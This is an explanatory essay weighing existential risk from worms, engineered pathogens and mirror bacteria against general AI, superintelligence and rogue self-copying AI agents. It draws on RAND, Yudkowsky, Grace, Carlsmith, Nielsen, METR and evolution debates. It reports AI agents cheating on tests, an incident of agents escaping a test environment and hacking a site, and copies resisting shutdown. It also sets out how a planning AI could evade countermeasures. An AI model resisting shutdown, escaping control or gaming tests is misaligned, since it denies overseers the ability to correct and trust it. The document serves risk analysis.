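In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes a study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They assumed that an AI wanted to exterminate humanity and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

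They concluded that firing all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 of them, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, though secretly producing huge quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

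None of these routes to extinction could happen by accident. According to Scientific American, the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, be able to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep going after society had collapsed. A system that met all four conditions would be close to highly capable general AI. If this is right, the first premise supports the opposite ranking for extinction, because even the least capable system that could cause it would not be simple.

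People could supply some of what a narrow AI lacks. A fanatical group could provide the aim, and a government could provide the weapons and factories. Continuing until everyone was dead would be harder, because the group would have to keep working while the society that fed and equipped it fell apart. A permanent dictatorship would avoid this problem by keeping the population alive and working. Narrow AI under human direction is therefore a more plausible route to a lasting loss of freedom than to extinction.

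The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing the last survivors need not be difficult, because once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to finish whatever it had planned. This weakens the argument that isolated communities would save the species, but only if the AI can hold on to power. It doesn't support the claim that a worm, or a launch computer that fails once, could cause extinction.

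A replicator that can live permanently in the environment is the main exception. Mirror bacteria, for instance, would not need to persuade anyone or control any factory once released. RAND's three scenarios didn't cover such an organism, so the finding that extinction could not happen by accident does not rule out accidental extinction from one.

Sotos's ranking is less affected because he counts the collapse of civilisation, as well as extinction, as an existential threat. By collapse he means a profound loss of technology, for instance to a point where people could no longer send signals to other stars. Humanity might recover from that in a few centuries, so his argument is better suited to ranking global catastrophes than permanent ones.

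### Do they doubt superintelligence, or just expect it later?

People who worry first about simple or narrow systems disagree about what comes afterwards.

| Source | Main worry | View of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sotos | Narrow software that helps people make plagues | May never appear, and would add little risk if it did |
| Richards and colleagues | Misuse of AI and flawed AI | Very unlikely to cause extinction, though it could |
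| Marcus | Unreliable AI with broad access | No immediate prospect, but future AI may be harder to control |
| Transformer | AI that excels in one dangerous field | General AI poses "unique and terrifying risks" of its own |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Different catastrophes at each stage of AI | Danger peaks after AI begins to improve itself |

The arguments in the first three rows rely to different degrees on doubts about what AI can do. Sotos argues partly that human-made plagues would be the dominant risk even if superintelligence arrived, so evidence that it was coming soon would not by itself change his mind. Marcus wrote in March 2023 that large language models had little to do with general intelligence, and their progress since then has made that harder to defend. Richards and colleagues rely less on such doubts. They accept superintelligence for the sake of argument, and expect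 people to have several chances to intervene before it could survive without them.

Transformer argues, as do Turchin and Denkenberger, that people have neglected earlier dangers while discussing later ones. This is a claim about attention, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence being unlikely. Someone can agree with it and still believe that general AI is much the greater existential risk.

Turchin and Denkenberger also think that delaying superintelligence for decades would leave humanity exposed to simpler threats for longer. As networked machines spread, viruses with narrow AI would have more to attack. They also see a controlled superintelligence as the best chance of managing mature biotechnology, which thousands of people might otherwise be able to misuse.

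## Why do others rank highly capable general AI first?

People who rank general AI first argue that it could notice people fighting it and change its plans, which a worm or a virus cannot do. They think this matters more than how soon or how cheaply somebody can build each kind of system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the control of AI, made much of their case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He called smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

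Bostrom's emphasis also shifted toward AI. In 2002, he put the misuse of self-copying nanomachines first in his list of possible sudden extinctions. Bostrom (2009) listed designer viruses, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence together as severe existential risks of this century. In 2014, he published a book on superintelligence. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he argues in it that true AI might be more dangerous than every previous technological threat, even nuclear weapons. That comparison covers only earlier technologies, so it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is more dangerous than future engineered viruses.

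The case has five main premises:

1. People can study a simple replicator and devise a countermeasure that it cannot foresee.
2. A general AI can foresee countermeasures and respond to them.
3. Extinction requires reaching scattered survivors and preventing recovery, which favours a planner.
4. A general AI could design or release any simple replicator, so its risk includes much of theirs.
5. People may build such an AI soon, and it may be misaligned.

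### Why does it matter that an opponent can plan?

WannaCry's copies were coded to look up a web address and stop if it was live, so they stopped encrypting files when a researcher registered the address. A general AI in the same position could have noticed that the address had gone live and removed the check, or it might have expected somebody to find this weakness and left the check out from the start.

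A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Say that defenders try ten countermeasures, each with an independent 50% chance of working. A replicator with fixed rules survives only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.1%. Now say that the opponent finds a way round nine in ten of the countermeasures that work. Each then has only a 5% chance of lasting success, and the opponent survives all ten with a probability of 60%. The defenders are equally skilled in both cases. (They could also adapt in turn, so a great deal depends on whether the AI really is that much better at it than they are.)

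Yudkowsky's chapter describes an AI that would combine its abilities the way a hacker combines several minor flaws to take over a computer. If people blocked one path, the AI would choose another.

The confidence that an AI would win such a contest comes largely from comparing species. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that humans defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons rather than growing better claws, and that nothing about their soft bodies would have warned other animals of this. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them picture Einstein beside an ordinary person, when the differences between humans are tiny on the scale from amoeba to human. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, uses the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans do have the one advantage over AI of making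 the first move.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes this account of human power, arguing that humans are powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Even with the help of John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build an atomic bomb. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore gain little power, particularly if people gave it no money, rights or positions of authority.

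This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman AI would quickly take over, but it is much weaker against a large number of AIs. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that millions of AIs of human-level ability could threaten humanity without superintelligence if they controlled large parts of the economy and weapons systems. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. On her account, their chance of taking over depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it goes into gaining power. AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

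The first premise is weaker than the second. One of the best reasons to doubt it, found in Yudkowsky's chapter, is that attack tends to need less sophistication than defence. Guns preceded bulletproof vests by centuries, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. People can understand a threat and still have no countermeasure, or none they can deploy everywhere, as might happen with mirror bacteria. Some simple replicators also get round countermeasures without foreseeing them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and an AI worm can try a second weakness when defenders have fixed the first. The premise fits NotPetya much better than it fits the replicators people fear most.

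### Could a general AI reach the last survivors?

Yudkowsky noted that "there is a large gap between almost extinct, and extinct". An ordinary epidemic slows as its hosts become scarce, but a planner trying to kill everyone could keep searching for survivors.

A general AI could strike as often as necessary and stop survivors from rebuilding in between, and repeated strikes are far more likely than a single one to kill everyone. If 1,000 isolated communities each have an independent 1% chance of surviving a disaster, the probability that they all die is only 0.004%. If the disaster strikes again, with the same odds for whoever is left, that probability rises to 90%, and after a third strike it is 99.9%. Most simple replicators cannot keep striking like this, though one that lived permanently in soil and water would keep returning without any plan.

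A general AI could also cause an existential catastrophe while leaving people alive. Cappelen and colleagues count as existential a future in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not one in which AI systems govern and leave people considerable personal freedom. Anyone who thinks that permanent AI government would also destroy humanity's prospects should rate the risk higher than Cappelen and colleagues do. A virus, by contrast, can do lasting harm to human freedom only by wrecking the society that protects it.

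### Why would an AI need its own factories first?

Unlike a virus, a planning AI needs to keep running after the people are dead. Yudkowsky's chapter addresses this problem with "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In his example, an AI designs custom molecules, gets commercial laboratories and a human helper to produce them, and uses the first crude molecular machines to build better ones. He imagined that it might have advanced nanotechnology within about a week. Self-copying matters here because it could let the machinery grow exponentially, with atoms as a ready supply of identical parts.

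Many people find this story hard to believe. In online debates, some have proposed replacing the self-copying factories in it with engineered pandemics, which need far less new science. Yudkowsky objected that a pandemic would kill the people who keep the AI's computers running and leave nothing to do their work, so killing them makes sense for the AI only once it has its own manufacturing. He gave the example of algae, which are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. A superintelligence might repurpose them to build the computers it needed.

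Self-copying therefore matters for different reasons in the two cases. A virus does its harm by spreading, whereas an AI's self-copying factories would be dangerous mainly because the AI would no longer need people, whatever it then used against them.

Others in these debates thought ordinary robots might be enough. Much of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain humans, and an AI would not have to keep those parts going. Yudkowsky did not think a moderately intelligent AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but he expected a superintelligence could.

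AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, raises the same dependence as an objection. In anything like today's world, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and replace broken parts. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

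An AI could try to learn these skills, but it would have to test them before relying on them, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could also try to persuade or coerce the engineers, though it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries. Or it might not care whether it survived, but then it probably has no long-term aims and so has less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide, which happens among humans, would still be a danger.

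Caring about the distant future makes an AI unlikely to exterminate people soon after it is built. This protection may be temporary, because companies have their own reasons to automate factories and power stations, so an AI might only have to behave well and wait. One reader of the post complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties because it left out how the AI might try to solve them. That seems fair, since the replies address one obstacle at a time, while a capable planner would look for a combination of partial solutions.

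The objection is also no reason to worry less about simple replicators. Depending on human hosts doesn't stop a virus from killing them, because a virus cannot plan ahead.

### If an AI helps to release a virus, whose risk is it?

In an essay on the website Edge, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence could quickly develop all sorts of technologies, including advanced molecular manufacturing, weapons of all kinds and self-replicating robots for colonising space. If it can make anything people can make, it can make any replicator they can. The risk from general AI would then seem to include the risk from replicators, and so could never be smaller.

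That last step is a mistake. People might release a virus before general AI exists, or without using it, and the resulting disaster would not become an AI disaster just because a later AI could make the same virus. The risk from general AI includes only the replicators that it releases for its own purposes and, more debatably, the ones that it helps people make.

How to count the ones it helps people to make can decide the whole ranking. Take these invented chances of an existential catastrophe this century, divided into four routes that do not overlap:

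- People release a replicator they made without general AI (1%).
- People release a replicator that an obedient general AI helped them make (3%).
- A misaligned general AI releases a replicator (2%).
- A misaligned general AI causes the catastrophe in some other way (3%).

| Question that decides where a disaster belongs | Simple replicators | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the damage? | 6% | 3% |
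| Did people or an AI choose to do it? | 4% | 5% |
| Would it have happened without general AI? | 1% | 8% |

(For the second question, the table counts human decisions under replicators. For the third, it assumes that nobody on the second route would have succeeded without the AI.)

The total is 9% in each case. Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines should use the first question, because a vaccine works against a virus no matter who designed it. Someone deciding whether to build general AI should use the third, but subtract any disasters people would later have caused without it.

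Cappelen and colleagues count misuse by terrorists among the ways extremely powerful AI could destroy humanity. In a footnote, they accept that one could blame another cause instead, especially if a fairly weak AI gave marginal help to an already very powerful organisation. Whether a catastrophe counts against general AI therefore depends partly on how much the AI contributed. A plague would count if a superintelligence designed it for somebody who knew no biology, but not if expert biologists designed it with the help of Sotos's narrow software.

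### Would alignment solve the problem?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the greatest danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever controls it, so the danger would remain even if researchers learned how to make general AI do what its users want. Nielsen's central example is a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligence to design a virus and help release it.

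Such people have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders worked on chemical and biological weapons to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give similar groups the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

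Dangerous knowledge may spread even if every leading company's AI is aligned and refuses to share it. Armies, open-source developers and people who prize unrestricted knowledge will disagree about what an AI should refuse, and some of them will build systems with fewer limits. Removing limits from an existing model can also be cheap. Nielsen cites a group, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, that spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

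This argument relies on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technology that is cheap and easy to make and use could end humanity or kill most of it. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and mentions mirror bacteria as one candidate. Superintelligence might find in years a recipe that people would otherwise have found in centuries or never. Nielsen grants that the hypothesis is "not about ASI specifically" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If it is false, giving everyone a superintelligence is much less dangerous. Nobody can test the hypothesis yet, and Nielsen reports that a respected acquaintance considers it extremely unlikely.

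If the argument is right, general AI is a larger risk by the third question in the table, and loss of control to AI is a smaller part of that risk. With the invented figures, perfect alignment would remove the last two routes, which total 5 percentage points, and leave the other 4. Nielsen thinks alignment could also increase the risk from the second route, because companies can sell aligned systems more easily and alignment research therefore speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities.

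Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will cope, as they have before. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses and investigate people who want to misuse it, and they will have AI to help them. Nielsen answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. It also requires defence to be feasible, an assumption that already raised a problem for the first premise.

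### Which technology should come first?

AI's possible help with defence also affects which dangerous technologies people should want first. Other things equal, Yudkowsky wanted aligned AI to come before nanotechnology, because AI could help people deal with nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not help them deal with AI. Bostrom gave much the same reason in 2002. Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology might make unsafe AI easier to build by supplying more computing power.

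Suppose each technology has a 10% chance of ending civilisation when it arrives, but AI that arrives first and goes well would help cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, if AI comes first, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if nanotechnology comes first.

This conclusion depends heavily on other things being equal. If a delay gave researchers time to cut the risk from AI to 1%, putting nanotechnology first would also give 89%, and the order would make no difference. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives his more general principle: slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. Whether to slow AI down then depends on how dangerous it is to wait. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group, reports that Bostrom considers the "state risks" of staying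 in the present situation low relative to the "step risk" of creating superintelligence. This is one reason he finds rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable.

So a person can want AI to arrive before nanotechnology and still want it to arrive slowly. They also don't have to think AI is the greater risk to want it first. In the example, both risks start at 10%, and the order matters only because one technology can help reduce the risk from the other.

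### Why would a general AI be misaligned?

Carlsmith's report breaks the fifth premise into six claims: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform experts; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on all six, so doubting a few of them is reason to doubt it much more. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would have a 26% chance of being true together.

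The argument that highly capable AIs may seek power relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it continues to exist and has more resources, so AIs with quite different aims may all resist shutdown and compete with people for resources.

Cappelen and colleagues turn the chain round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways. AI might never become powerful enough, or people might ban it. If powerful AI does appear, it might have no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do. Humanity needs only one of these safeguards to hold, so the chance of disaster is

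P = (1 − s1)(1 − s2)(1 − s3)(1 − s4)

where each s is the chance that a safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed. With a 50% chance for each, P is about 6%. To bring P down to 1%, each would need a 68% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Giving each safeguard a 68% chance of working may be more confident than it sounds, because the later figures assume that earlier safeguards failed. If researchers cannot make an AI's aims safe, they may well be unable to read its aims reliably either. The time period also matters when using the formula to compare AI with replicators. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, so their P should be larger than a risk of the same kind measured over this century.

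Grace finds gaps in the case for misalignment too. An AI can be useful without pursuing one aim at every opportunity. It might act as if it wants a company to make money, for example, without ever considering taking over the world to achieve that. Demand for AI that pursues goals might also stay small, though this has become less plausible since 2022 because developers now build agents specifically to carry out long tasks.

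Grace's point about values is more persuasive. Some writers fear that leaving one component of human values, such as boredom, out of an AI's values would produce a terrible future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but an AI that has learned from thousands of photographs almost never does. An AI that learns human values from examples may likewise get them roughly right, and people already live with others whose values differ somewhat from their own. The comparison doesn't apply to an AI that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want it too. Grace acknowledges that such an AI's real values could be almost anything.

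Grace also tests the argument against corporations, which pursue goals that differ from those of most people, seek power, and can do things that no individual can. If the basic argument were sound as it stands, Grace says, corporations would already have destroyed the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate and who need a living planet. Grace answers that the argument should then state this difference. Stating it would strengthen the case for ranking general AI first, because people would not restrain an AI with its own factories in this way. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no way to become convinced that it is overwhelmingly likely.

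Agar's *Don't worry about superintelligence* argues that it is rational to proceed as if people will solve the problem of superintelligence, and that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay AI's benefits. This is sensible advice for problems that allow several attempts, but Yudkowsky worried that the first AI to pass some threshold might be able to prevent a second.

### Would people have time to step in?

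Richards and colleagues expect people to have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument and sets it out formally. Under this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could decide differently at each of these points.

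Swoboda and colleagues doubt that humans could reliably stop an AI once it became superintelligent. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into military networks, so it would not need anyone's permission to obtain resources or weapons. It could store copies of itself in many places to survive a shutdown attempt. Power grids and banks might also depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do great harm.

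They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous AI before they finish building it and then agree not to finish it. Models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory paused.

The dismissal of the later checkpoints is convincing for superintelligence, partly because of how Swoboda and colleagues define it. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning, is by definition better at getting past a checkpoint than people are at guarding it. A general AI at the level of human experts might not be. It might fail at hacking or persuasion, as human experts often do, and it might still need power and chips from people who are watching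 it. That dependence, which AI Impacts describes, could give people several real chances to intervene.

As with superintelligence, the reliable time to stop mirror bacteria is before anyone creates them, and people might be unable to recall them afterwards. The case for ranking superintelligence higher is therefore weakest against replicators of this kind. It is stronger against worms and ordinary viruses, because people can keep improving their defences after an outbreak begins.

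## Could self-copying AI agents become uncontrollable without being superintelligent?

A large population of self-copying AI agents that nobody runs would be an intermediate case between computer worms and superintelligence. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks. Each copy might be about as capable as a competent software engineer, so no single one could outwit a government. The worry is that there could be a great many of them, and they could change their approach whenever people blocked it.

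METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did much to develop the idea of uncontrollable self-copying AI agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), its researchers tested models for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In November 2024, METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, which describes how a population of these agents might start, grow, face attempts to shut it down, and cause harm.

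### How would the copies start and pay their way?

An AI doesn't have to escape from a company to start such a population. The 2023 study left escape out of its definition because the model's trained parameters may already be public. Somebody could download an open-weight model, retrain it to be better at copying itself, tell it to start, and leave it unsupervised.

The copies would then have to support themselves. Grey and Segerie, drawing on METR's work, say this requires making money, acquiring computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. The 2023 study lists freelance work and cybercrime as possible sources of income.

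In *Here is a little Q&A*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) treat the price of computing as one of the main variables. If a processor costs $1 an hour to rent, an AI that steadily earns more than that can spend the surplus on new copies. The table adds an invented one-off cost of $720 to set up each copy.

| Earnings per hour | Time for one copy to save $720 | Doubling time of a large population | Copies each one pays for if it lasts 60 days |
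|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | Never | Shrinks | 0 |
| $1.10 | 300 days | 208 days | 0.2 |
| $1.50 | 60 days | 42 days | 1 |
| $2.00 | 30 days | 21 days | 2 |

(The doubling times assume that copies pool their savings and that nobody shuts any of them down.)

The last column is the reproduction number. It depends on the profit margin, so an AI that earns $2.00 has ten times the reproduction number of one that earns $1.10. But margins in honest work would probably be thin, because companies can run similar models on cheaper processors, and competition between them should push prices down towards the cost of running the model. Crime might pay better, and stolen computers would cut costs, but both give somebody a reason to hunt the copies down. Segerie and Gédéon themselves expect the number of copies to level off.

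A population of very capable agents might also run in fewer places than its size suggests. In a reply to Segerie and Gédéon, Hjalmar Wijk roughly estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 20 machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and could produce perhaps 15,000 tokens a second over an ordinary data-centre connection. That would be enough for 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, and unplugging the installation would stop them all. Smaller models could spread out more but would be less competent.

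Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who joined the same discussion, guessed that such agents would need to be as competent as "a decent but not amazing software engineer". Grey and Segerie report that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate, and that autonomous replication was estimated to require completing tasks that take weeks. Air and colleagues cite a METR finding that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, models would reach 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, around the spring of 2027. Models below that threshold have already copied themselves across test networks, but those networks were easy to enter and nobody fought back. The ability to complete longer tasks matters for surviving against opponents.

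### What harm could a large number of copies do?

According to the 2023 study, even fairly crude threats could do significant harm if enough copies carried them out. The copies might also spend their money on running faster, retraining themselves or possibly training more advanced successors.

Having many copies helps most when attempts fail at random. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding at a task, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds. But if the model lacks a skill the task requires, every copy will lack it too. A population of copies would therefore be most dangerous at first in work made up of many small, similar jobs, such as fraud or breaking into badly defended computers.

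That could be extremely expensive without killing many people. Like worms, the copies would have to do lasting physical damage to cause a global catastrophe, unless they helped somebody make a pathogen. Greater numbers wouldn't automatically enable them to do either. The argument for a greater danger is that the population would survive long enough to gain abilities it lacked at the start.

### Is there a point of no return?

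Segerie and Gédéon argue that once an AI can pay for its own survival and adapt to avoid shutdown, it will probably be too late to stop it. By then, they think, people will have shared the model's files too widely to delete them. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, which depend on it for deliveries. Even restarting every cloud provider would not be enough, because a single copy could survive on somebody's own computer and spread again from there.

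When an agent has many copies, at least one is likely to survive even a thorough clean-up. If 1,000 copies were running in separate places and a clean-up had an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it would almost certainly miss some, about ten on average.

A second clean-up immediately after the first would have a 90% chance of finding every remaining copy. Ten copies would need 6.6 doublings to grow back to 1,000. If the population doubled every 21 days, that would take 20 weeks, so monthly clean-ups would eliminate it. If it doubled every three days, it would recover in 20 days and monthly clean-ups would fail. In practice, the surviving copies would also be harder to find than the average copy, and anyone who still had the files could launch new ones.

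Wijk likewise thought it might be "quite tough" to shut down every rogue AI operation, even if the copies were only about as capable as humans, because so many processors around the world are privately owned. But he thought people could certainly limit the scale of these operations, and he would be surprised if the rogue AIs could compete with lawful organisations that had far more processors.

Self-copying AI could survive permanently without people permanently losing control. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, and that civilisation has coped with the rest. Segerie and Gédéon accept that the first self-copying AIs may be "very dumb", and that people could probably stop any that disrupted society too much. Their main warning is about an AI that can adapt fully, including by modifying itself and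 resisting shutdown. They put a 60% probability on such an AI setting off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

They gave no calculation for that figure. Asked how much time was left, they said it might be six months or five years, the longer of which would end in 2029. Segerie later conceded in the comments that it had been "a bit too much" to write that humanity was approaching a point of no return and would be lost without a treaty, but still thought self-copying agents might be very hard to stop.

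### Would better-resourced AI leave them behind?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave the main sceptical reply to Segerie and Gédéon. He argued that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to resist attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to spend large sums, they would attract the police. Ngo agreed that superintelligences could overcome these obstacles, but thought people overrate the threat from AIs of roughly human ability.

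Ngo compared self-copying agents to North Korea's weapons programme during a race between the United States and China to build something far more destructive. The smaller programme could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind, and governments able to stop the main race could also deal with it. He worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people would deploy deliberately, some of them to develop better AI.

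However, rogue copies might not have to do all their own research. They could steal a company's latest model or download each new open-weight one, and would then trail the leading models by however long that took. Segerie expected most of the copies' improvement to come from open-source developers, who have commercial reasons to make agents cheaper and more independent. But anyone can download the same models, so downloading them wouldn't put the copies ahead of the people hunting them.

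The disagreement is sharpest over what happens if governments slow AI development. Self-copying agents would not obey the slowdown and could catch up while companies waited. Ngo thought a world able to pause AI could easily restrict rogue agents too. Greenblatt thought this was probably true (about 60%), but estimated that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

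An effect like that could matter even if the copies never killed anyone. Suppose a slowdown has a 50% chance of working, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 2% if it works and 10% if it fails. The overall risk is then 6%. If rogue copies cut the slowdown's chance of working to 40%, the overall risk rises to 6.8%. Most of the existential risk from moderately capable copies may be indirect, because they could weaken people's control of more capable AI.

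METR's later work also focuses more on what happens inside AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for the first comprehensive assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 study of whether AIs could already start "rogue deployments" within the companies that make them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent inside a company may already have access to powerful computers, so it wouldn't need to earn money to rent them, and the company's own research could improve it. This fits Ngo's view that AIs that people deploy themselves are more worrying.

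### When would the copies start to evolve?

Natural selection requires copying, inherited variation, and differences in survival or reproduction caused by that variation. A million exact copies of one model, with the same instructions, meet only the first condition. Some will last longer because they run on neglected machines, but their descendants do not inherit that advantage. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so random copying errors produce far less variation than they do in living things.

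| What differs between copies | Do new copies inherit it? | Can selection act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine each copy runs on | No | No |
| Instructions, notes and tools that copies edit and pass on | Yes | Yes, within the limits of what the model can do |
| Trained parameters that copies retrain and pass on | Yes | Yes, over a wider range, but retraining takes more computing power |

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes as one starting point a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For replicators that copy themselves whole, with no new variation, a simple version is

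Δm = V / m

where m is the average number of copies each replicator leaves in the next generation, V is the variance in that number due to inherited differences, and Δm is how much the average rises in one generation. If half the population leaves 1 copy each and the other half leaves 1.2, m is 1.1, V is 0.01, and the average rises by about 0.009. If all the replicators are identical, V is zero and nothing changes. AIs that design their own successors need a different theory, because they can choose improvements instead of waiting for random ones. People will also decide, at least at first, which lines of AI get computing power.

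Selection can make AI agents less obedient even if none of them has the goal of disobeying. If the copies in the earlier table that earn $2.00 an hour are instructed to send 50 cents of it to the person who launched them, they double every 42 days. If one copy in a thousand loses that instruction through an editing mistake, it keeps the money and its descendants double every 21 days. Those descendants will make up half the population after about 14 months, although nobody planned it and the model is no smarter than before.

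Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI systems would work like natural selection and give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Competition between companies could also produce these drives, so his argument doesn't depend on AIs escaping.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that whether selection makes AI selfish depends on who does the selecting. Breeders made dogs docile by choosing which ones reproduced, and AI companies likewise keep the models that customers find useful and obedient. Even ruthless competition for customers need not favour selfish machines. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

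Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. One reason, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, is that AI can pass on traits it acquires during use and improve itself by design. The small models that left notes for later copies have already passed on acquired traits in a laboratory.

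Maarten Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues overstate how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding AI can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Their point about testing is sound. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses will miss the fault 90% of the time, but a billion uses by customers will produce about 1,000 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. That's true, but a company can give millions of customers the same faulty model at once, which no breeder could do with a dog.

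They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues worry that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to start reproducing. Boudry answers that today's models only appear to deceive, because their survival doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Readers of his essay replied by citing a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had not evolved to survive, which supports Boudry's account of where their behaviour came from. But it also means that an AI can do harm, and perhaps begin to copy itself, before selection has given it any interest of its own.

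Selection would build complicated new abilities by blind trial and error, which would be far too slow to matter. Boudry refers to what self-replicating machinery can do after a few million generations, but with a generation of three days, one million would take more than 8,000 years. Segerie agreed with Ngo that evolution is much slower than deliberate design. Losing a restriction is a much simpler change, and took only about 20 doublings in the example of the lost instruction. So selection is more likely to make the copies harder to control than to make them much cleverer. Greater ability would have to come from the copies' own research or from the people who publish better models.

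Boudry has also called computer worms a natural experiment lasting decades. Some were built to change their own code, yet none has taken over the internet. However, most of these changes only disguise the worm and don't create new abilities that selection could build on, so the record is better evidence about defences against worms than about how self-copying programs could evolve.

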